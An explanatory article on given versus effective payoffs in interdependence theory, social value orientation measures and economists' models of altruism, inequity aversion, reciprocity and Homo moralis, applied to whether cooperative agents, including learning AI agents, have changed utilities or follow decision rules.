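# Given and effective payoffs: do cooperative AI agents have changed utilities or follow decision rules?

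## What are given and effective payoffs?

In social psychology, given payoffs are what each person gets from each combination of choices, before taking into account any concern for others, the future or principle. Effective payoffs are the values that guide a person's choice once those concerns are included. The distinction is part of interdependence theory, which describes how people in pairs and small groups affect one another. The American psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published the theory in 1959 and revised it in 1978. They called the change from given to effective payoffs the transformation of motivation.

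Suppose two partners want to see a film together but like different films. Their tastes determine the given payoffs. If one partner also cares whether the other enjoys the evening, the film she likes less becomes more valuable to her, and she may willingly choose it. An observer who knew only her taste in films would then predict the wrong choice.

The same gap can appear whenever an agent, human or artificial, gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate. The agent may value the outcomes differently from the payoffs the situation assigns, or it may follow a rule, such as taking turns, without weighing the outcomes each time. Telling these explanations apart requires some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

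### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. In the one below, Rose picks a row and Colin picks a column, neither knowing the other's pick. Each cell holds Rose's payoff first and Colin's second.

| | Colin cooperates | Colin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rose defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation to defect on a cooperator, the 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, the 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and the 0 the sucker's payoff. Any game whose payoffs fall in that order is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

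A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. Rose's best response is to defect whether Colin cooperates (she gets 5 instead of 3) or defects (she gets 1 instead of 0). A choice is dominant if it gives a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does, and here defection is dominant for both. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. The dilemma is that it gives each player 1, when both would get 3 by cooperating.

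Many games have no dominant choice. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass equally well if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria of this coordination problem, and a driver cannot choose well without some idea of what the other will do.

### Why Thibaut and Kelley needed a second matrix

In *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*, Gaines (2016) traces interdependence theory to the field theory of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who explained behavior by the person and the surroundings together. Thibaut and Kelley extended the idea to pairs, whose interaction depends on both partners and on the situation they share. They opened *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) by promising to begin with "relatively simple assumptions" and to add more only when necessary (quoted by Machia in *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships*). One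 of these assumptions was that people pursue their own outcomes.

Experiments showed that the 1959 theory needed an addition. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies in which strangers played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously, for fairly large sums, with no contact before or afterwards. Cooperating could not bring them a reputation or a returned favor, yet a substantial number cooperated. Early work on such games also found that people tended to be consistently cooperative or consistently selfish. In the late 1960s, David Messick, Charles McClintock and others began to describe players as pursuing joint or relative outcomes as well as their own. Van Lange and colleagues credit this research with inspiring the move from the 1959 theory to the 1978 one.

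Critics also pushed the theory in this direction. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, says that other psychologists classed the 1959 book as "social exchange" and complained that it left no room for people's preferences to change as they dealt with one another. Kelley disliked the exchange label. In *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), he and Thibaut described their subject as interdependence and represented each situation with two matrices.

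Kelley and Thibaut's given matrix covers more than cash prizes. In the passages that Borden quotes, it arises from the environment and institutions in combination with a person's own needs and skills, so it includes a dislike of vacuuming. It excludes any response to the other person's outcomes. The effective matrix contains the contingencies "operative at the time the behavior occurs", and this is the matrix they tied closely to what people do.

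They also measured how far two people's interests conflict in a matrix by splitting each person's payoffs into three parts. In the matrix above, Rose averages 1.5 when she cooperates and 3 when she defects, so cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1.5 (reflexive control). She averages 4 when Colin cooperates and 0.5 when he defects, so his cooperation raises her payoff by 3.5 (fate control). Whether their choices match changes her average by only 0.5 (behavior control). An index built from these parts runs from −1, where the two people's interests are exactly opposed, to +1, where they coincide. For this Prisoner's Dilemma, it is about −0.69.

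People may not really begin from a given matrix. Kelley tried to capture the given and effective matrices by asking 96 students to rate events with a partner who had no preferences, and then with a partner who had clear ones. Borden objected that these are two different given situations. He added that long-standing partners already know how the other feels about a chore, and that good experiences together can change how much someone likes it. In that case the given payoffs have changed, and there is no separate transformation to find. Kelley held that the two-step process was the real structure of a relationship, not just a story couples tell. Borden's objection is weaker for laboratory games, where an experimenter writes down the given payoffs before anyone plays.

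### Five ways to transform the matrix

Kelley and Thibaut described four orientations besides plain self-interest. A person may try to maximize the other's outcome, maximize the joint outcome, minimize the difference between the two outcomes, or maximize the difference in her own favor. Rose's effective matrix replaces her own number in each cell with the result of applying her orientation's formula to both numbers in that cell. The table shows the results for all five orientations.

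| What Rose maximizes | Both cooperate | Only Rose cooperates | Only Rose defects | Both defect | Dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Other's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Joint payoff (the sum) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Relative payoff (own minus other's) | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Defect |
| Smallest difference (minus the gap) | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | None |

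If Rose is self-interested, her effective payoffs are the same as her given ones, but if she is altruistic, they are Colin's given payoffs. An altruistic Rose therefore gets 3 from cooperating and 0 from defecting when Colin cooperates, and 5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting when he defects. Cooperation is her dominant strategy, and she most prefers the outcome in which Colin exploits her by defecting while she cooperates.

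With joint payoff, cooperating yields 6 and defecting 5 if Colin cooperates, and cooperating yields 5 and defecting 2 if he defects. Cooperation is again dominant, though by only one point in the first case. In Borden's version with money, two partners each press a black or a red button. Each wins $1 if both press black and loses $1 if both press red. If only one presses red, that partner wins $2 and the other loses $2. The couple's total is +$2 if both press black, −$2 if both press red, and zero if they press different colors, so black is the better button whatever the partner does. If both players maximize the sum, their effective matrices are identical and the index of correspondence rises to +1.

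A competitive Rose gains 5 by defecting, whatever Colin does, while a self-interested Rose gains only 2 or 1. An onlooker couldn't tell the two apart, because both would defect here, just as Rose would cooperate whether she was altruistic or maximizing joint payoff. This is one reason psychologists turned to other tasks to measure how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. They often express that weight as an angle, called the person's social value orientation.

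Minimizing the difference behaves unlike the rest. If Colin cooperates, Rose closes the gap by cooperating. If he defects, she closes it by defecting. She has no dominant choice, and if Colin shares her orientation the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a coordination problem like that of the two drivers. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. They are also equally good in her eyes, since the gap is zero in each, although one pays both players three times as much as the other. (Economists' models of inequity aversion avoid this odd indifference by keeping the person's own payoff in the formula.)

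AI researchers have borrowed the scheme. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the altruistic and competitive transformations to introduce agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. For such an agent, the reward from the environment corresponds to the given payoff. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, describe the individualistic, competitive, cooperative and altruistic cases for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

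The table also helps interpret experiments. Suppose Rose learns that Colin has already defected. Cooperating gives her 0 and defecting gives her 1, so only the altruistic and joint orientations still favor cooperating. Van Lange and colleagues report that at most about 5% of people cooperate in this position. A study by Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad raised the figure to 45% by telling participants that the other player had just been through a breakup and asking them to imagine how she felt. So empathy can produce something close to the altruistic matrix. Without it, hardly anyone acts like a pure maximizer of joint payoff, who would cooperate even with a known defector because that gives the two players a total of 5 instead of 2.

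A mixture of orientations fits the ordinary pattern better, and Van Lange and colleagues argue that concern for joint outcomes and concern for equality usually work together. If we subtract the gap between the two players' payoffs from their sum, Rose's effective payoffs become 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for either mixed result. She now cooperates if Colin cooperates and defects if he defects. If she has to choose first, she should cooperate whenever she thinks his chance of cooperating is better than one in four. But a person who follows the rule "treat others as they treat you" would also match Colin's choice, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Rose is acting on these effective payoffs or following the rule.

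Outside the laboratory, a transformation may not fit any formula. In Borden's worked example, a man rates cleaning the apartment together with his partner at +3 and leaving it all to her at +8. When he considers how she feels, and that he enjoys doing things with her, cleaning together rises to +8 and leaving it to her drops to +6, so he now joins in if she cleans. His new ratings can't be derived by giving her ratings a fixed weight.

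### Taking turns and other policies

All the transformations so far revalue the outcomes of a single meeting. Kelley and Thibaut listed two other kinds that do not, and Borden describes these more briefly.

In a transpositional transformation, a person changes the order of events by committing herself first. For example, she announces that she will clean the apartment, and her partner then chooses knowing this. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to cooperate doesn't help Rose, because a self-interested Colin will respond by defecting. But if both want to minimize the difference between their payoffs, it solves their coordination problem, because once Rose has openly cooperated, Colin's best response is to cooperate too.

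In a sequential transformation, people consider past and future interactions and adopt a policy, such as taking turns at a chore. The matrix's rows and columns then represent policies, and its cells show the long-run or average results of following them. *Interdependence, Interaction, and Relationships* (Rusbult and Van Lange, 2003) also lists long-term goals, along with concern for a partner's welfare, among the considerations behind transformation.

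If Rose and Colin take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5. That is more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection but less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If the temptation payoff were 9 instead of 5, each would average 4.5 by taking turns, which is more than steady cooperation gives them.

Another policy is to cooperate in the first round and afterwards copy whatever the other player did last. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the only alternative is to defect every time. Rose's average payoffs per round, counting nothing but her own points, are these:

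| | Colin copies | Colin always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose copies | 3 | 0.9 |
| Rose always defects | 1.4 | 1 |

Copying is now the best response to copying, so Rose can sustain cooperation for ten rounds without caring about Colin's payoff, as long as she expects him to copy too.

### Two accounts of cooperation

Kelley and Thibaut's list therefore suggests two different explanations. On the changed-utility account, a cooperative agent maximizes one stable function of the payoffs, and that function depends on more than its own payoff. Each of the four outcome transformations defines such a function. On the decision-rule account, a cooperative agent chooses its actions by a procedure other than maximizing a stable function of the payoffs, such as taking turns or copying the other player's last move. Another such procedure is team reasoning, in which a person asks "what should we do?"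 and does her part in the best joint plan.

The original theory does not always clearly separate changed utilities from decision rules. Kelley and Thibaut still wrote their policies into a matrix with payoffs in its cells, and a person might choose a policy because its long-run payoff is highest. She would then be maximizing when she picks the policy and following a rule at each move. Habit can also make the two hard to tell apart. Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues (1997), in *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships*, describe partners who meet the same conflict so often that they come to make the transformation quickly, with little or no conscious thought. Someone who gives way out of habit may no longer be weighing anything. The terminology is also confusing. Van Lange and colleagues, in the 2007 chapter, call maximizing joint payoff and minimizing difference "decision rules", but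 a person who does either is still maximizing a function of the payoffs and so falls under the changed-utility account.

The two accounts can both fit everything an agent has done so far but give different predictions when the situation changes. Suppose one Rose maximizes joint payoff in each round and another copies Colin's last move. If Colin always cooperates, both Roses cooperate every time. If the temptation payoff then rises to 9, the first Rose starts to defect, because one defection brings the pair 9 points in total and mutual cooperation only 6. The second keeps cooperating because Colin has. If the temptation payoff returns to 5 and Colin defects instead, the first Rose cooperates, because a total of 5 is better than 2, while the second defects from the next round on. These predictions hold only if an investigator fixes the utility function and the rule before looking at the new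 choices, because one who may rewrite Rose's utility afterwards can make it fit either result.

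## How is concern for others measured, and what does it predict?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor measure of how much people care about others, because people with different orientations can make the same choice, and their choices can also depend on what they expect the other player to do. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock got around these problems with decomposed games, in which one person chooses how to divide points or money and the other only receives the result. The chooser therefore doesn't have to predict what the other person will do.

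The triple-dominance measure, a widely used test of concern for others, has nine items. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the chooser can take 500 points and give the other person 500, take 560 and give 300, or take 490 and give 90. The first option, which is prosocial, has the largest total. The second, which is individualistic, gives the chooser the most points. The third, which is competitive, gives the chooser the biggest lead, 400 points, but 70 fewer points than the second, so only someone who wants to be ahead would pick it. Researchers assign a person to one of these types if at least six of the nine choices fit it. The type is called the person's social value orientation (SVO).

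### From types to weights

Donald Griesinger and James Livingston turned these types into a continuous scale in 1973. They plotted a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis, with the available options lying on a circle around the origin. Suppose Rose values each option at

a × (own payoff) + b × (other's payoff).

Her favorite point on the circle then lies in the direction of her weights, *a* across and *b* up. That direction makes an angle θ with the horizontal axis, where tan θ = b/a, so we can tell from her choice how much she values a point for Colin relative to one for herself. At 0° she is an individualist, at 45° she values his points as much as her own, and at 90° she is an altruist. At −45° she is a competitor, who would give up almost a point to take one away from him.

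This is the changed-utility account in its simplest form, because a single angle settles every choice. But it leaves out equality. At 45°, Rose is indifferent between 75 points each and 150 for herself with nothing for Colin. Paul Van Lange's integrative model of 1999 therefore has three weights:

value = w₁ × (own payoff) + w₂ × (other's payoff) + w₃ × (equality).

If equality is measured as the negative of the gap between the two payoffs and all three weights are 1, the even split is worth 150 to Rose and the lopsided one 0. Van Lange argued that prosocial people care about both the other's outcome and equality. Daniel Eek and Tommy Gärling replied in 2006 that prosocials prefer equal outcomes to the largest joint outcome.

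Individualists may care about equality too. In the experiments in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?* (van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006), individualists demanded equal outcomes in interdependent situations, just as prosocials did. The paper suggests that fairness norms may override a person's orientation. If so, some of the equality in people's choices comes from following a norm, and fitting a larger w₃ would describe their behavior without explaining it.

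### The slider measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test that gives each person an angle. It has six main items, each a line of possible divisions between two endpoints. The six lines connect four points that stand for the ideal altruist (50 for self, 100 for other), prosocial (85, 85), individualist (100, 50) and competitor (85, 15). People mark the division they like best on each line. In the online version they move a slider, and Rose might answer like this:

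| Item | One end (self, other) | Other end (self, other) | Rose's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 71, 49 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 84, 66 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Mean | | | 85, 70 |

The score is

SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50)).

The formula subtracts 50 because the circle's center is at (50, 50), not at zero. Rose's score is arctan(20/35), or about 30°.

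To divide the scale into types, Murphy and colleagues calculated how a perfectly consistent person of each type would score. An altruist gets 61.39° and a competitor −16.26°. A prosocial who maximizes joint payoff can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°, because every point on item 5 gives the same joint payoff. An individualist can score from −7.82° to 7.82°, because every point on item 1 pays her 85. The cutoffs lie halfway between the closest scores of neighboring types. Altruists score above 57.15°, prosocials between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitors below −12.04°. Rose's score is in the prosocial range.

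Rose's score of 30° does not mean that she values Colin's points at 0.58 (tan 30°) of her own, because the six lines cover only part of the circle and so distort the angles. If she maximized her own payoff plus a fixed fraction of Colin's, she would choose an end of nearly every line. Any fraction between 0.43 and 1 would produce the same six choices and a score of 37.09°. Any fraction between 0 and 0.41 would give 7.82°, so someone who values another person's points at 40% of her own would get the score that Murphy and colleagues interpret as perfectly individualistic. That was also the most common score in the study.

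Intermediate scores mostly come from people who stop partway along a line, as Rose does on items 4 and 5. A fixed weight on Colin's payoff gives her no reason to stop there. Van Lange's equality term could explain her stopping at 75 each on item 5. Stopping at 84 and 66 would mean either that extra points or larger gaps matter progressively less or more in her utility function, or that she answered imprecisely.

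Nine further items separate concern for equality from concern for the joint payoff. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% came closer to equalizing payoffs and 45% to maximizing the total. People in these two groups can get the same angle on the main items but prefer different divisions when an unequal one would produce a larger total.

People's answers are fairly stable. When 46 people took the slider test twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category, and the angles from their two tests had a correlation of 0.915, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Almost everyone (98%) also gave transitive answers, meaning that if they ranked one type of division above a second and the second above a third, they ranked the first above the third. This fits the changed-utility account, which requires a consistent ranking, but a person following a simple rule, such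 as "split as evenly as possible", would be just as consistent.

*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* retested 88 students over a longer interval and again found the slider more reliable than the older measures. It also found that the slider sorts random answers unevenly among the types, which the scoring formula helps explain. Someone who marks the middle of every line gives herself 80 points on average and the other person 62.5. Her score is 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range, although she has expressed no concern for anyone.

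### How well does orientation predict cooperation?

In a second study, Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider test and then play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants' angles correlated with cooperation at 0.239, roughly in line with larger reviews. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30. If half the players were prosocial and half of all choices were cooperative, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of prosocials and 35% of everyone else cooperated.

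Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9%. Balliet and colleagues found a stronger correlation when players earned nothing (0.39) than when they earned money (0.23). With real money, orientation accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, reviewed 770 studies of 51 traits in six economic games. SVO had the strongest relationship with prosocial behavior of any trait, but its correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. In social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation was 0.28. Unlike the 2009 review, this one found no reliable difference in SVO's correlation between paid and unpaid games. Thielmann and colleagues caution that even 0.26 may overstate how well SVO predicts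 behavior, because SVO tests involve dividing points and so resemble the games they are supposed to predict.

The correlation also depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. SVO was unrelated to responders' decisions (−0.03). The two-weight formula explains this result. Rejecting an offer costs both players money, so neither an individualist nor a person who maximizes joint payoff would do it. People who reject low offers must be responding to something else, such as inequality or the proposer's behavior.

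These correlations are less disappointing given how inconsistently people behave. According to Thielmann and colleagues, earlier research found correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 when people played the same game again, but only about 0.40 between their behavior in different games. If someone's generosity in one game only weakly predicts her cooperation in another, a questionnaire is unlikely to predict it much better. Kelley, in a passage Borden quotes, described tendencies to transform payoffs as dispositions to the degree that they are "stable over time and general across situations", and SVO is clearly more stable than it is general.

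People's expectations of the other player predict whether they will cooperate much better than SVO does. Across the studies that Pletzer and colleagues combined, expecting cooperation had a correlation of 0.63 with cooperating, compared with 0.32 for SVO. Prosocials also expected more cooperation than others did, which accounted for a little over a third of the relationship between SVO and cooperation. The correlations imply that SVO and expectations together account for about 43% of the variation in cooperation.

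Some people may decide to cooperate first and then justify it by predicting that the other player will too. Pletzer and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because an earlier review of 104 studies found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. That is decent evidence but not proof, since a person can decide before researchers ask what she expects.

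The size of the correlation is hard to explain with only a weight on the other's payoff. Self-interest and joint-payoff maximization each give Rose a dominant choice, so her expectations shouldn't matter. Yet Pletzer and colleagues found that even individualists and competitors were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to.

### Does the selfish response come first?

If moving from given to effective payoffs takes mental effort, people who have to hurry should behave more selfishly.

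Nancy Yovetich and Caryl Rusbult tested this prediction in 1994. They studied accommodation, which means responding constructively instead of retaliating when a partner has been rude or inconsiderate. People with little time to respond were less accommodating than people with plenty of time. When participants recalled real incidents, they also reported having considered less constructive reactions than the ones they chose. Both results are consistent with people first wanting to retaliate and then deciding on a kinder response. The recalled incidents are weaker evidence, because people may like to remember having restrained themselves.

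Later experiments with strangers suggested the opposite. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more to a shared pool of money when they had to decide quickly, and proposed that cooperation is often the intuitive response. A group of 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017. When they included the many participants who missed the deadline, people told to decide quickly contributed almost the same amount as people told to wait.

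The results may conflict partly because people differ in their first response. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* combined eight studies with 5,232 participants to examine this. Individualists who took longer to respond cooperated more, as the two-step theory predicts, but prosocials who took longer cooperated less.

In the later evidence, cooperating seems to be the quick option for many prosocials, which does not support the idea that everyone begins with a selfish response and then corrects it. This does not refute Yovetich and Rusbult, who studied provocation by a partner, when people are tempted to take revenge and not just to seek a larger payoff. Response times also do not reveal the steps of someone's thinking. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so a prosocial may cooperate quickly because her effective payoffs make the choice easy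 or because she follows a familiar rule.

### Can a fixed weight explain how people treat different partners?

Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello published an experiment in 1975 in which one orientation led to different behavior with different partners. They first used decomposed games to classify people as cooperative (roughly today's prosocials), individualistic or competitive. Each person then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one of three programmed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or tit for tat, the copying policy described earlier. The broad pattern was as follows.

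| Orientation | Against "always cooperate" | Against tit for tat | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Cooperated | Cooperated | Defected |
| Individualistic | Defected | Cooperated | Defected |
| Competitive | Defected | Defected | Defected |

Fixed weights can explain the individualists' behavior. An individualist has no reason to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate or defect regardless of what the individualist does, but against tit for tat, as in the earlier ten-round example, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection. The individualists' concern for the other player can stay at zero throughout, as long as they work out how each partner responds. Fixed weights can explain the competitors just as easily. Competitors cannot get ahead of tit for tat by cooperating, but they gain a 5-point lead by defecting in the first round and keep it by continuing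 to defect.

The prosocials are the difficult case. Someone who maximizes joint payoff should keep cooperating even with a partner who always defects. A smaller weight on the partner's payoff doesn't help, because with the payoffs from the previous section, no single weight makes Rose both cooperate with a constant cooperator and defect against a constant defector. She cooperates with the cooperator only if she values Colin's points at more than two-thirds of her own, since she gives up 2 points to give him 3. She defects against the defector only if she values his points at less than a quarter of her own, since by cooperating she would lose 1 point to give him 4. Worse, a weight between a quarter and two-thirds makes her exploit the cooperator and cooperate with the defector.

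This result depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff is 4, the mutual-defection payoff is 2, and the others are unchanged, a weight of one-half makes Rose cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. To rule out a fixed weight, an investigator therefore has to choose the payoffs carefully, and preferably test the same people with more than one set.

Van Lange's three weights account for the prosocials' choices more easily. If Rose's weights are equal, she values the mixture of joint payoff and equality described earlier, so she matches what she expects Colin to do. Her weights stay the same with every partner, and only her expectation of what the partner will do changes. Kuhlman and Marshello's results therefore count against a single fixed weight on the other's payoff, but not against the changed-utility account as a whole. A rule of treating others as they treat you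 would fit the prosocials' choices just as well.

A decomposed game is a better test because the recipient's next move cannot affect the result. Rose could divide the same points with someone who had helped her and with someone who had cheated her. If she maximizes a stable function of the two payoffs, she should choose the same division both times, even if the function gives weight to equality. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) reports experiments of this kind on how people's allocation preferences change when they learn about the recipient's intentions or past behavior. It treats this responsiveness as a trait separate from general generosity.

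In the Batson and Ahmad experiment described earlier, learning about a known defector's breakup made people much more willing to cooperate with that player, which is further evidence that weights can change. One could still say that Rose's weight on Colin's payoff rises when she feels sorry for him and falls when he cheats her, but her utility would then depend on what she knows about Colin as well as on the payoffs.

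## How do economists write concern for others into a utility function?

Economists use the term other-regarding preferences for utilities that depend on other people's payoffs as well as one's own. They write such a preference as a formula with one or more weights, work out how a person with those weights would act, and then look for the weights that best fit people's choices. In outcome-based formulas, a person's utility depends only on who ends up with what. In others, Rose's utility also depends on why Colin acted as he did, or on what would happen if he acted as she does.

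One way to compare the formulas is by whether they allow conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with people who cooperate and not with those who defect. The prosocials in Kuhlman and Marshello's experiment behaved this way. The examples below use the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, with a temptation payoff of 5, a reward of 3, a punishment of 1 and a sucker's payoff of 0.

### Altruism and inequity aversion

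In the 1970s the economist Gary Becker modeled altruism by adding a share of the other person's payoff to one's own:

U = own + w × other.

As the previous section showed, no single w makes Rose a conditional cooperator with these payoffs, because she cooperates with a cooperator only above 2/3 but with a defector already above 1/4. In general, if T, R, P and S stand for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs, she needs a weight that satisfies

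(T − R) / (R − S) < w < (P − S) / (T − P).

The left side is the number of points Rose gives up for each point she gives Colin when he cooperates, and the right side is the same ratio when he defects. A linear altruist can therefore be a conditional cooperator only in games where she gives up fewer points for each point she gives a cooperator than for each point she gives a defector.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, proposed a formula that responds to inequality instead:

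U = own − α × (Colin's lead) − β × (Rose's lead).

A player's lead is the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other player's, or zero if they aren't ahead. Economists often call α, which measures how much a player minds being behind, envy, and β, which measures how much they mind being ahead, guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that neither is negative and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β.

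If Colin cooperates, Rose gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so she cooperates if her guilt weight β is above 0.4. If Colin defects, she gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects however large or small her envy weight α is. If β is above 0.4, Rose is therefore a conditional cooperator, even though her weights stay the same whatever Colin does.

Envy matters when she doesn't know what Colin will do. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. Her effective payoffs are then 3 for mutual cooperation, −2.5 if only she cooperates, 2.5 if only she defects and 1 for mutual defection. She should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that Colin will cooperate is above 7/8. If her envy, α, rises to 1, the threshold rises to 12/13. A strongly inequity-averse person may therefore reliably return cooperation but seldom risk cooperating without knowing the other's choice.

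The formula also explains why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, which social value orientation did not predict. If Colin offers Rose $20 out of $100, accepting puts her $60 behind him and is worth 20 − 60α to her. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0, so she rejects if α is above 1/3.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin suggested in 2002 that people who are behind may still want to help. In their formula, Rose's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs. The weight on Colin's payoff is ρ if she is ahead and a smaller number, σ, if she is behind:

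U = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other, if Rose is ahead or level,

U = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other, if Rose is behind.

She cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is above 0.4, the same threshold as for Fehr and Schmidt's β. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5σ to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if σ is above 0.2. She is therefore a conditional cooperator if ρ is above 0.4 and σ is below 0.2.

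The two formulas are algebraically the same if we set β = ρ and α = −σ. They differ in the sign they allow for σ, which determines how a person who is behind feels about the other's gains. When Rose is behind, she would pay to reduce Colin's lead if she is envious, but would pay a little to increase it if her σ is positive. With a positive σ, she would also never reject an ultimatum offer of $20, since accepting gives both players more than nothing. Charness and Rabin needed to add reciprocity to explain rejections.

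### Reciprocity and intentions

An outcome-based Rose treats a Colin who chose to cooperate just like a Colin who had no other option. Rabin's 1993 model of fairness separates the two by putting kindness into the utility function:

U = own + (Colin's kindness to Rose) × (1 + Rose's kindness to Colin).

Rose's kindness depends on the highest and lowest payoffs she could give Colin in response to the choice she expects from him. It equals the payoff she gives him minus the midpoint of those two payoffs, divided by the difference between them. (Rabin leaves options that are worse for both players out of the midpoint, but this matrix has none.) If she expects him to cooperate, she can give him 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so her kindness is +½ or −½. If she expects him to defect, she can give him 5 or 1, and her kindness is again +½ or −½. We measure Colin's kindness to her the same way.

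With a cooperator, Rose now gets 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 by cooperating and 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25 by defecting. She defects, because the 2 extra points outweigh the pleasure of returning a kindness. If all the payoffs are reduced to a tenth of their size, the kindness terms stay the same, so cooperating is worth 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 and defecting 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and she cooperates. She cooperates with a cooperator whenever the payoffs are less than a quarter of their original size. With a defector she always defects, because being kind to someone who is unkind lowers her utility.

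In Rabin's model, Rose is therefore a conditional cooperator only when the stakes are low. This is a prediction about payoff sensitivity, or how much an agent's choices change with the size of the payoffs. In the linear formulas, by contrast, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best choice.

Rabin's formula needs more information than the earlier ones. Colin's kindness depends on what options he had, so if he could only cooperate, his kindness is zero and Rose takes the 5. It also depends on what Rose thinks he expected her to do, because that determines what he thought he was giving her. In this matrix, his kindness is the same whichever move he expected from her, but in other games a move can be kind under one expectation and unkind under another.

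Charness and Rabin used a simpler test, which only requires Rose to see what Colin did. Colin misbehaves if his choice rules out the outcome with the largest joint payoff, and Rose then gives his payoff less weight, possibly a negative one. In both versions Rose still maximizes a utility function, but it no longer depends on the payoffs alone.

### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull's *Homo moralis*, which they introduced in 2013, does not care about Colin's payoff at all. She mixes her actual payoff with the payoff she would get if he acted as she does:

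U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if Colin made the same choice).

The weight κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is her degree of Kantian morality, after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull argued that natural selection favors such preferences. (John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium uses a similar idea as a rule for choosing, without a utility of this kind.)

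If Rose cooperates with a cooperator, both parts of the formula equal 3, so her utility is 3. If she defects, she gets 5 but would get 1 if Colin also defected, so her utility is 5 − 4κ. She therefore cooperates if κ is above 1/2. With a defector, cooperating gives her a utility of 3κ and defecting gives her 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. When κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, she exploits cooperators and cooperates with defectors, much like the linear altruist. This happens because defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, while the moral part of the formula favors cooperation by the same amount in both cases.

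The result changes if the players move one after the other and each has an equal chance of going first. Rose then chooses a whole strategy, such as "cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection". If both players used it, they would earn 3 each. If both cooperated when first and always defected when second, one would get 5 and the other 0, for an average of 2.5. By returning cooperation, Rose therefore gains half a point in the moral part but loses 2 points in the selfish part once the other player has cooperated. Given the weights on the two parts and the even chance of each role, she returns cooperation if κ is above 2/3. She can still defect against a defector, because two people using her strategy would never defect first. So *Homo moralis* can be a conditional cooperator in the sequential game but not in the simultaneous one, although the payoffs are identical.

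| Formula | What it uses besides the actual payoffs | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|---|
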